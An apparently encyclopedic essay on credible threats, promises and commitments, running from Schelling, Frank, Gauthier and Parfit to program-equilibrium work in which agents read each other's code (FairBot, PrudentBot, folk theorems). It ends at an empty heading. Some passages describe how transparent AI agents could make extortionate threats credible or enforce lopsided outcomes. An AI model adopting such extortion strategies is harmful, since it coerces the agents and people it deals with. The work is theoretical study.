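# Credible threats between inspectable agents, and whether selection favors ruthless dispositions as much as kind ones

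## What makes a threat credible, and what does inspection change?

In game theory and the philosophy of practical reason, a credible commitment is a pledge that others have good grounds to believe, even though the agent making it may later want to break it. Those grounds can come from a contract, a reputation, or a character that shows on the face. An agent is inspectable, or transparent, to the degree that others can tell how it will decide before they deal with it. A person who blushes when lying is somewhat inspectable, and a program whose source code the other side can read is much more so.

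Inspectability helps honest agents, since partners who can see that an agent keeps its word will trust it. It also helps an agent that has committed itself to extort, to strike back or never to give way, because its opponents can see that commitment just as well. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of the question of whether competition among inspectable agents would spread ruthless dispositions as readily as kind ones. A disposition here is a standing rule for how an agent acts, including when following it leaves the agent worse off.

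### Why most threats are hard to believe

The modern discussion starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, such as bumping a car that refuses to yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Carrying out such a threat would harm both sides and gain the threatener nothing. A target who understands this can ignore the threat, unless the threatener has arranged to have no choice but to carry it out.

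Schelling's solution was that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows it. Insisting on the lower price achieves little. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays a cent over $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, for a house worth $20,000. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has not fooled anybody; as Schelling put it, the way to make someone believe a convenient claim is to "make it true". The trick needs a commitment that the buyer cannot undo and that the seller can see. (It has a weak spot as well, since the seller might pay the third party a little to cancel the bet.)

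Schelling then imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there wins immediately, because the other side can only take it or get nothing. If the two bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. If only some people treat the words as binding, and everyone knows who they are, those people have the advantage because only they can commit themselves.

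Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way of making such commitments. Inspectable agents would come close to having one. An agent whose decision rule already contains the commitment only has to let the other side read the rule. It doesn't need to make a bet, hold a ceremony or stake its reputation in front of an audience, and this works even between strangers who will never meet again.

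*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might make binding commitments, notes that credible commitments and general transparency could stabilize mutually beneficial agreements but also make threats more efficient. It also gives a reason to doubt that such systems will be able to read each other. Early writers on AI safety pictured compact designs that could check one another's code, but current training methods produce large, messy systems that may be about as opaque to each other as human brains are.

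### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguished threats from warnings, which ordinary speech often confuses. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, because she would much rather not. A threat is thus a conditional commitment to an act that would be worse for both sides, made to change what the other does. Unlike a plain commitment such as the house-buyer's, which fixes an action in advance, a threat fixes a response to what the other side does.

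Schelling argued that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as long as the target knows that the threatener will have to do it. In his example, I threaten at breakfast to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you give me the last slice of toast. If you know that I have arranged to have to do it, the threat works exactly as well as a threat to throw my scrambled eggs at you, even though I have more to lose.

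A promise is a commitment that the other party welcomes and can usually enforce or release. Schelling observed that corporations value the "right" to be sued because nobody would lend to a borrower who could not be held to the loan. Threats often need a promise attached, because a target who expects harm either way has no reason to comply. For example, a government that threatens spies with relentless pursuit must also promise immunity to those who confess if it wants them to come forward.

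According to Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a threat burdens the one who makes it if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. An agent that visibly keeps its promises therefore gives something up every time someone takes it up on one. An agent that visibly carries out its threats loses something only when it meets someone who will not give in, so if nearly everyone gives in, its ruthlessness does it almost no harm.

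### Extorting, retaliating and never yielding

At least three dispositions go by the name of ruthlessness, and selection need not treat them alike.

An extorter uses a commitment to harm, or to withhold cooperation, to take more than an even share of the gains. Schelling's example is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. (He is more likely to get it, Schelling added, if his eyes are bloodshot.)

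A retaliator leaves others alone until they attack or cheat it, and then hits back even at a loss. People often find such a threat easy to believe. Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had recalculated whether they should. Going to war with Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision rather than a reflex.

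An agent that holds to its demand whatever the other side does need not threaten any extra harm. The house-buyer with his bet, for example, just refuses to go above $16,000. Schelling thought that genuine obstinacy, or plain inability to grasp a threat, might also be a target's best defense, because a would-be threatener who sees it has no reason to start. If the threatener discovers the obstinacy only after committing, both sides end up worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit later called an agent who always carries out threats a threat-fulfiller, and one who never gives in to them a threat-ignorer.

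### Chicken and two bargaining games

The game of Chicken is the simplest model of a contest over who yields. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver named on the left.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by going straight if the other will swerve (4 rather than 3), and by swerving if the other will go straight (1 rather than 0). If neither can tell what the other will do, one equilibrium is for each to go straight half the time. Each then averages 2, and one meeting in four ends in a crash.

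If one driver's rule is "always straight" and the other driver can read it, the second driver can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and so swerves. The first driver gets 4, twice the average when both have to guess, without being more skilled or having a stronger car. Slantchev describes a military crisis with the same structure, in which each side loses 5 if both escalate. A country that leaves its choice to chance can expect −0.2. If it first burns the bridge behind its army so that it cannot back down, its rival retreats and it gets 1. This works only if the other side can still respond. Two drivers who both always go straight get 0, even if they can read each other's rules.

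Two other games recur in the literature. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a pot of money, and a responder either accepts it or destroys the whole pot. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a vow to refuse low ones is a threat in Schelling's sense. A proposer who could read the responder's rule "reject anything under 70 percent", and knew it was real, would do best to offer 70. In the Nash demand game, both players name a share at the same time. If the two demands fit within the pot, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. An even split is stable, meaning neither player could gain by changing only their own demand, but so is a 70–30 split. Against an agent that visibly demands 70 every time, a responsive opponent (one that sees the demand coming and makes its best reply) will ask for 30.

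### Why visible honesty pays, and why threats seem to follow

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) argued that although a blush may give away a lie, being a known blusher can be a great advantage in ventures that require trust. People want partners who would not cheat even when they could get away with it. Frank modeled tastes as emerging because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive, and a conscience is one such taste.

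Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* extended the idea to the emotions in general. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes the argument: guilt stops people from cheating even when cool calculation favors it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when cool calculation favors letting it go. Emotions that override calculation therefore make both promises and threats credible.

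The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar position from the theory of rationality. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally toward others who share it, because people with this disposition do best in dealing with each other. Gauthier's later essay *Assure and Threaten* (1994) sets this beside a parallel argument about threats, and tells two stories about neighboring farmers.

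In the first, one farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbor's. The neighbor will help with the early harvest only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he would gain nothing by returning the help. If he weighs only future consequences each time he makes a decision, he won't return it. The neighbor is a good judge of sincerity and predicts this, so both harvest alone. A farmer who really would return the help gets it, and is better off than if he had harvested alone, even after helping in return.

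In the second story, the farmers share a lane. The neighbor plans to stop maintaining it, knowing that the first farmer needs it and will keep it up alone. The first farmer could threaten to let it fall into ruin. The neighbor judges sincerity too well for a bluff to work, but a real willingness to let the lane go would work, and the first farmer would lose nothing by it as long as the neighbor gave in. Every consideration that favored the sincere assurance seems to favor the sincere threat too.

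Gauthier tried to distinguish the two by proposing that carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than never having made it. Returning the neighbor's help passes this test, but ruining the lane fails, since the farmer would have done better to make no threat and maintain the lane alone. Gauthier accepted that the test undercut his earlier defense of deterrence, but he still allowed many threats as part of a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose by it on one occasion and still gain from the policy overall, so the policy can pass even when the single threat fails. He still ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, where the agent would lose more by carrying out the threat than the policy had ever gained. He also suspected that threat policies benefit the threatener mainly against people who are not fully rational, because the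 rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance.

Some experimental evidence supports treating anger as the counterpart of the honest blush. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an online ultimatum game for one dollar in which the responder first sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded at least 70 percent, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50 percent, which they found believable anyway, her expression made no difference. The responder was a trained actress sending a preset message, so the experiment is evidence that people believe an angry face, but much weaker evidence that an angry face is reliable. Smiles showed nearly the reverse pattern. In a game where each player could cooperate or cheat, those who smiled more did cooperate more, but their partners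 did not reliably cooperate in return, though other studies have found that they do.

Theorists disagree about whether emotions can make threats credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) derives the power of a spoken threat from anger and frustration, whereas earlier formal work assumed the power to commit. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review of Frank's theory, interprets it as a version of Gauthier's view, rejects its game-theoretic model, and considers how much of the theory, if any, can survive without that model. The difficulty is explaining why a rational agent would, when the time came, carry out a commitment that leaves it worse off. This is a serious problem for people, who can reconsider, but matters less for an agent with a fixed rule, which does not choose again when it is time to act.

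### Selection, and what counts as genuine

A disposition is genuine if the agent really acts on it when the occasion comes, at whatever cost. A genuine extorter harms the victim who refuses to pay, where a bluffer would walk away. The test for kindness is the same: the genuine cooperator returns the help after his own crops are in. Feelings do not enter into it. Under perfect inspection a bluff earns nothing, so the rewards of being feared, like the rewards of being trusted, go only to agents that have the real disposition. (Under weaker inspection, imitators can collect some of them.)

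Selection is any process by which dispositions that earn more become more common. Parents may pass them to offspring, people may copy successful neighbors, or developers may keep the programs that score well. Whether it is rational to hold a disposition, which was Gauthier's concern, makes no difference to this process, which depends only on what each type earns. The standard model is the replicator equation:

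dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population with disposition i, fᵢ is the average payoff to that disposition, f̄ is the average payoff across the population, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which the share changes. A disposition's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below, and the further the payoff is from the average, the faster the share changes. A share of zero stays at zero, so a new disposition has to enter by mutation or invention before selection can act on it.

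In a population whose members are paired at random to play Chicken, suppose a share x always goes straight and the rest always swerve. Those who go straight average 4(1 − x), and those who swerve average 3 − 2x. When drivers who go straight are rare, they average about 4 while swervers average about 3, so their share grows. As it grows, they crash into each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up half the population. Everyone then averages 2, compared with 3 in a population of only swervers. Replacing the swervers with agents that can read their opponents does not help if those agents swerve both for drivers who always go straight and for one another, because every payoff stays the same.

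## If transparency rewards trustworthiness, does it reward threats too?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined that cheap, accurate lie detectors had made everyone transparent, so nobody could deceive anybody else. He also supposed that everyone was "never self-denying", meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. (Such people can still love their families, whose happiness is part of their own.) He asked which changes of disposition would benefit them. He first considered becoming trustworthy, and much the same reasoning then led him to a far less attractive disposition, that of carrying out one's threats.

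### From promises to threats

A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. Once he is home, paying her would only make him worse off. He knows he never does what is worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell this from his blush or his tone of voice, so she leaves him in the desert for the night. He cannot solve this by deciding to keep the promise, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. A trustworthy man would have had to pay the reward, but he would have got home and been better off.

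Gauthier's harvest story has the same structure. Parfit then replaced the promise with a threat. Like Schelling, he distinguished threats from warnings, which hurt only the listener if the speaker carries them out. Parfit's threat-fulfiller knowingly acts against his own interest only when carrying out a threat, and he makes a threat only if he expects to gain by it.

Among transparent people who never act against their own interests, someone disposed to carry out his threats can expect to gain a great deal. They believe him, and they give in because refusing would be worse for them. He might use this power only to deter aggressors, but he could also threaten to stay out of a joint venture unless he got the largest share, and he would get it. Someone worse could threaten to destroy himself and the others unless they became his slaves.

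Parfit's answer to such people was to become a threat-ignorer. A threat-fulfiller who can see that his target ignores threats will leave the target alone, because if he made a threat, he would have to carry it out and would be worse off himself. Parfit adapted an emergency version of this defense from Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him visibly insane for a short time, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture can no longer influence him, so the robber does best to run before the police arrive.

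Parfit thought that in a transparent world it would probably be best for each person to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer. Being trustworthy would let people join agreements that require some self-denial, and ignoring threats would save them from slavery.

### My Slavery

In Parfit's story "My Slavery", two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow the island up. He makes the other work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he keeps dialing a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave his slave a life worth living, since below that level the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing.

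The slave frees himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. There is only a small risk that the other man will threaten him anyway, because any new threat would now plainly be bad for the man who made it. By bad luck, the threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment that the other has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the other has just picked. The threat-ignorer ignores him, the threat-fulfiller carries out the threat, and they both die.

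Parfit judged that the slave had been rational to change himself, given what he could expect at the time. But Parfit thought it was still irrational for the slave to refuse to hand over the coconut, since he knew that refusing would be a disaster for him and do nobody any good. Parfit called this combination "rational irrationality".

### What each disposition is worth

In "A World Without Deception", an appendix to the book, Parfit worked out how much each change of disposition would be worth, which depends on what everyone else is like. He started with a population where everyone is transparent and never self-denying, which he called the Status Quo.

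| Change | Worth most when | Worth least when | Can it raise someone above the Status Quo? | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming trustworthy | everyone else is trustworthy | nobody else is | Yes | They often gain too |
| Becoming a threat-fulfiller | nobody else ignores threats | everyone else ignores threats | Yes | Someone else loses |
| Becoming only a threat-ignorer | everyone else fulfills threats | nobody else does | No, it only prevents losses | Threateners lose a victim |

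In a population of purely self-interested people whose dispositions are visible, the first person to change gains a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller, at most a little by becoming trustworthy, and nothing by becoming a threat-ignorer. The threat-fulfiller's gains shrink as targets learn to ignore threats. Trustworthiness becomes more valuable as it spreads, because trustworthy people can make agreements with one another that create new benefits at nobody's expense.

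Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose two people can share 10 units, and split them evenly if neither makes threats. A threat-fulfiller demands 8 and leaves 2 for anyone who gives in. If a fraction p of the people he meets ignore threats, he averages 8 − 3p, which falls from 8 to 5 as p rises from 0 to 1. A threat-ignorer always gets 5. Someone who gives in gets 5 − 3q, where q is the fraction of threat-fulfillers among the people he meets. Ignoring threats is therefore worth 3q per meeting, and it is worth nothing when there are no threat-fulfillers around. (How that affects threat-ignorers over many generations is a matter for evolutionary models.)

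Parfit said that each person would probably do best to make all three changes and become a trustworthy, threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer. He added that if everyone adopted both dispositions about threats, they might all end up worse off than if nobody had. Each person gains from his own change but may lose more from everyone else's. This has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The incentive to become ruthless would disappear if everyone were certain to copy whoever changed first, but Parfit thought that unlikely in a large society.

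Parfit's final recommendation was milder and left out threat-fulfilling. Once everyone ignores threats, the power to make them is useless, and anyone who has it still risks foolishly making one. He may therefore do better to give it up, but he should go on ignoring threats, because a few people would exploit him if he stopped, even if most are too good-natured to. This is sensible where threat-ignoring has already spread. As long as plenty of people still give in, threat-fulfilling remains advantageous, and Parfit's reason for dropping it doesn't apply.

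Threat-ignorers can also do harm. The strong often don't need threats, because they can hurt the weak without harming themselves, so a warning is enough. Weak people with a weapon that would destroy both sides could protect themselves by visibly becoming threat-fulfillers. Parfit suggested that this may be part of why the French strategist General Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the protection would vanish if the strong became threat-ignorers, because they would then be safe from extortion and also free to bully anyone whose only defense is the threat to retaliate.

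Parfit saw that imperfect transparency would hinder ruthless people. Where people can partly hide their characters, someone might carry out a threat that harms him only slightly, just to look like a threat-fulfiller, so others would reasonably doubt that he would carry out one that harms him badly. Parfit remarked that a threat-fulfiller should therefore welcome infallible lie detectors.

### When ignoring threats fails

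The defense works because threat-fulfillers make threats only when they will benefit from doing so. Parfit acknowledged that this was an assumption and that it might occasionally fail, as it does in the coconut story.

How often ignoring threats can fail before it stops being worthwhile depends on how bad the threat is. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that each side loses 100 if the threat is carried out. A threat-ignorer normally gets 5 from a threat-fulfiller, but loses 100 whenever the other lapses and threatens him anyway. If that happens in one meeting out of 35, he averages 2, the same as if he had given in every time. If each side would lose 1,000, one lapse in 335 meetings is enough. The threatener suffers just as much from these lapses, so he has every reason to be careful, but on an island with one bomb, even a single lapse could be disastrous. Parfit held that the benefits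 of ignoring threats would heavily outweigh the risks. This is plausible for modest threats, but for the very worst ones it holds only if threateners almost never lapse.

Parfit's slave was also lucky. He could safely become a threat-ignorer only because his master, "foolishly", had not threatened to set off the bomb if he did. A more careful master would have made that threat at the outset, and the slave, who still never acted against his own interests, would have stayed a slave. If the slave had become a threat-ignorer first, the threat would have been useless. The outcome depends on who commits first, so both have a reason to hurry.

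This maneuver works only on agents that choose their own dispositions. An animal that inherited its stubbornness, or a program released with a rule against giving in, already has the disposition, so it can't be deterred from acquiring it. For the program, the threatener would have to deter the developer instead. In this respect, agents that ignore threats are safer if selection gave them that disposition than if they had to adopt it themselves.

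### Can it be rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A disposition may benefit its owner overall and still call for an act that does its owner only harm. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether such an act can be rational, many of them with nuclear weapons in mind. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) describes the standard case, the Deterrence Paradox. The leader of a superpower faces an enemy who may attack and who can read her character too well for her to bluff. She wants as little harm as possible to either side. If she sincerely intends to retaliate, an attack becomes less likely. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm, because the two sides will never face each other again and there would be nothing later to deter.

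David Lewis's *Devils Bargains* (1984) frames the puzzle as a moral one, in which it may be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to fulfill it. Anthony Kenny had concluded that forming the intention must be wrong, while Gauthier argued in 1984 that fulfilling it must be right. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), partly agreed with Gauthier, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis and Gregory Kavka treated making the threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions.

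Gauthier argued in 1984 that a person who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. In his view, a leader benefits, or can expect to benefit, from being someone who would retaliate, and being such a person means retaliating if deterrence fails.

By 1994 Gauthier no longer believed this about single threats. In *Assure and Threaten*, he explained the change by what an agent has learned by the time he must act. Once the neighbor has helped with the harvest, the farmer who promised to return the help knows that his plan has worked. The farmer whose threat about the lane has failed knows that he would have done better not to make it, and carrying it out would mean ignoring what he knows. Gauthier therefore proposed a new test, which requires that carrying out a commitment leave the agent better off than never having made it.

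The new test also excluded some friendly assurances, as Gauthier showed with another harvest example. The farmer will get 5 if he works alone. If his neighbor helps and he helps in return, he has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0, which averages 6.4. The neighbor gets 9 by refusing to help, and 10 by helping if the farmer is certain to return the help. But if the farmer will return it only when his own luck is good, the neighbor can expect just 8, and refuses. So the farmer has to promise his help whatever his luck. A farmer who follows Gauthier's test cannot sincerely make that promise, because if his luck is bad he will be worse off than if he had never made it. Because he cannot be trusted to help at a loss, he misses a good deal, as the man in the desert did.

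Gauthier's allowance for general policies avoids this problem, but it also permits threats, such as a firm's standing policy of retaliating when competitors cut prices. He acknowledged that his theory, extended this way, no longer sharply separates assurances from threats.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit replied to earlier statements of Gauthier's view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), an essay he had finished in 1994. He took the principle that it is rational to act on a beneficial disposition and tried to find a version that could withstand the coconut example.

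If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that the agent had good reason to acquire, then the man on the island acts rationally in refusing the coconut and dying. Gauthier once accepted this, but later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. When the fatal threat comes, the man seems to lose that reason, so he is free to hand over the coconut.

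Parfit changed the story to get around the condition. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has been good for him overall, even if it kills him today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will be free very soon if he gives up the coconut. The amended principle still implies that it is rational for him to refuse and be blown to pieces. Parfit saw no reason why the man should act on a disposition that will kill him merely because it once saved him.

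Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still makes one's life go better. That would resolve the bomb case, but it would also undermine his defense of promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while he is negotiating an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, and he could break his word quickly and secretly, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so. Parfit had thus found no version of the principle on which the man should hand over the coconut and the promiser should also keep his word.

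He also rejected the 1984 argument. A deterrent policy needs only the intention to retaliate, since no retaliation takes place if the policy works. In other cases the costly acts do take place, but Parfit saw them as unwelcome side effects of a useful state of mind. The man who drugged himself to defeat the robber may, before the drug wears off, beat his children because he loves them and burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does, these acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they are rational, because they come from a disposition it was good to have. Parfit found that very hard to believe, and it is hard to disagree with him. Even so, taking the drug saved the family, and the example bears only on whether the acts that followed were rational.

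### Do assurances and threats stand or fall together?

MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories achieves what he wanted. Suppose an agent adopts the intention to cooperate because others will see it and cooperate with her. Once they have done so, the intention can do nothing more for her, so by the standard she used in adopting it, she should drop it and cheat. Others can foresee this, so they never trust her. Threats fail for the same reason, since the intention to retaliate has no further use once an attack has come. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. An agent who keeps her original desires and goes on consulting them will end up doing what a plain self-interested calculator would do.

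MacIntosh does not think Gauthier's later theory gives any good reason for treating assurances and threats differently. A person who keeps an assurance gives up what she could have gained by cheating, and a person who carries out a threat also gives something up, though usually much more. MacIntosh asks why a rational agent who can do the first could not also do the second. Gauthier could reply that the person who keeps her word is at least better off than if she had never given it. MacIntosh answers that a threat may offer a very good chance of the best outcome of all, and that an agent who refuses to threaten gives up that chance immediately.

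He also thinks the later theory contradicts itself. Suppose the leader in the Deterrence Paradox could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would make an attack less likely, so she ought to do it, judged by what makes her life go better. But it would also give her an intention the theory condemns, so she ought not to do it.

MacIntosh's own solution is that a fully rational agent changes her desires. When being committed to retaliation would benefit her, she comes to want to retaliate against anyone who attacks despite a threat that made attack less likely. In the same way, she comes to care more about keeping her promises than about what she could gain by breaking them. She then has no temptation to go back on her commitments, because carrying them out is what she most wants to do. On his view, she can change her desires without brainwashing, just as people can change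 their beliefs in response to new evidence without technology. This is the most doubtful part of his theory, since people usually cannot drop a deep aversion just because it has become inconvenient. It is less far-fetched for an agent whose goals somebody else can rewrite.

If agents can change in this way, Parfit's threat-ignorers have a new problem. Suppose that what is worse for an agent depends on what it wants. An agent that has come to want to retaliate then loses nothing by retaliating, so by Parfit's definitions it is giving a warning rather than a threat. Someone who ignores threats but heeds warnings would give in. To be safe, he would have to refuse any demand backed by a desire that the other agent acquired in order to make that demand. He would then need to be able to tell how the other agent came to have its desires, as well as what it will do.

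### Which question matters for selection

Parfit, MacIntosh and Gauthier (in both his periods) agree that a sincere willingness to carry out threats can be worth having. They disagree about whether carrying one out is rational, and whether a rational person could therefore be sincerely willing to do it. Only the value of the disposition bears directly on selection. If the coconut's owner dies because he ignores threats, there is one fewer threat-ignorer, whether or not his choice was rational. But the type can still prosper if this disposition lets most threat-ignorers live in freedom.

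The dispute about rationality matters indirectly, when agents reconsider their commitments. An agent that decides again at every step what to do will suffer from MacIntosh's reversion problem, and anyone who can inspect it will disbelieve both its threats and its promises. Selection can then favor whatever stops the reconsidering, such as a strong emotion or a fixed rule. Such a device need not support threats and promises equally. For example, an agent could adopt Gauthier's 1994 test as a fixed rule. It would keep its assurances as long as it ended up better off than if it had given none, and it would never carry out a single failed threat. Others would trust such an agent and have no reason to fear it.

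How well the 1994 agent would do depends on which agents it meets. In the 10-unit example, it gets 5 from a partner who gives in to threats, while a threat-fulfiller gets 8. From a partner who ignores threats, the 1994 agent and the threat-fulfiller each get 5, but the threat-fulfiller also risks a fatal lapse. If the 1994 agent itself gives in to threats, it gets 2 from each threat-fulfiller it meets. It therefore needs a rule for responding to threats as well as one for making them. Gauthier suggests that the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance, which would provide that rule.

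## What can agents enforce when they read each other's programs?

A policy of resistance is a rule about how to treat other agents' rules. If the rule is written as a computer program, it can inspect the other agent's program before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a theory of games on this possibility. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs its own player's move, which is either an action or a probability for each action. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could expect a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

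The owners choose their programs, but after that nobody chooses again, so MacIntosh's reversion problem doesn't arise.

The standard test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, both defect and get 1.

### Cooperating with a copy, and cooperating on proof

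Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, letter for letter, and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This kind of cooperation breaks easily. If two programmers with the same idea name a variable differently, their programs will defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. They wanted a program that responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it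 finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

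FairBot can search for a proof forever, which no real program can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, proved that two copies still cooperate when each checks only proofs up to some maximum length, provided the maximum is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that they would defect.

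They also studied the mirror image of this program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. By the same theorem, two copies of this more trusting program prove that they will defect, and do, even though it seems the kinder of the two. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gave a computer-checked proof that when the trusting program meets the wary one, the trusting program cooperates and the wary one defects. With the payoffs above, the trusting program gets 0 and the wary one gets 5. A visibly trusting program therefore can't win cooperation, even from a program that is willing to cooperate, unless that program can verify that it will get cooperation in return.

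Barasz and colleagues were not satisfied with FairBot either, because it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, when it could score 5 by defecting against them. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

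Agents can also use simulation instead of proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the chain ends. This program is easy to write, and it works even against opponents whose code is hard to interpret.

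### What the folk theorem allows

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's general program assigns each player a part in a plan and punishes anyone who submits a different program. The punishment holds the offender to the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he makes his best reply, which is also the most he can guarantee himself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. Tennenholtz proved that any plan that gives every player at least this payoff can be a program equilibrium.

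Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for games that the same players repeat many times. Tennenholtz's version covers only plans in which the players randomize independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removes this restriction. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, it constructs a set of conditional commitments. Their equilibria yield every pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the guaranteed amount and that some joint plan, possibly involving a shared lottery, can produce.

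The commitments have to meet conditions too. Each must respond to the commitment that the other player has chosen, rather than to the action that results from it. Otherwise there may be no consistent outcome, as when two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. The commitments are also voluntary, in that either player can decline to make one and just play the original game, without the other's commitment being able to react to the action he picks. For the shared lottery, each player secretly picks a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two and dropping any whole number gives a result that neither can bias. (With more than two players, the theorem still holds if those who punish can coordinate.)

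One of their examples shows how wide the range of enforceable outcomes is. Two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Each can guarantee 2 by fighting. If they randomize independently, the best equal result is an average of 3⅛ each, which they reach by each fighting five times in eight. If a fair coin decides who relinquishes, they average 5 each. A lottery that one player wins 80 percent of the time gives averages of 8 and 2. The theorem covers both lotteries, and even the player who averages 2 cannot do better by changing his commitment alone.

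Agents that can read each other's programs can therefore enforce lopsided outcomes as firmly as fair ones. Kalai and colleagues suggested that a narrower set of commitments that leads only to fair outcomes might be desirable, but someone would then have to decide which commitments the players may use.

The guaranteed amount protects an agent little when the other side can do great harm. Parfit's slave could guarantee himself almost nothing while his master had the bomb, so the theorem allows an equilibrium in which he stays a slave. This holds even though setting off the bomb would also kill the master. An equilibrium requires only that neither side would gain by changing its own program, and nobody carries out the punishment while both keep theirs.

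Barasz and colleagues pointed out that programs can also punish or reward any feature of another program's code. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with unconditional defectors. No program can do best against every possible opponent, because any program could face an opponent that defects against it alone. Barasz and colleagues did not expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, but demanding a larger share is a less peculiar condition, and it benefits the program that sets it.

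### An extortionate equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma

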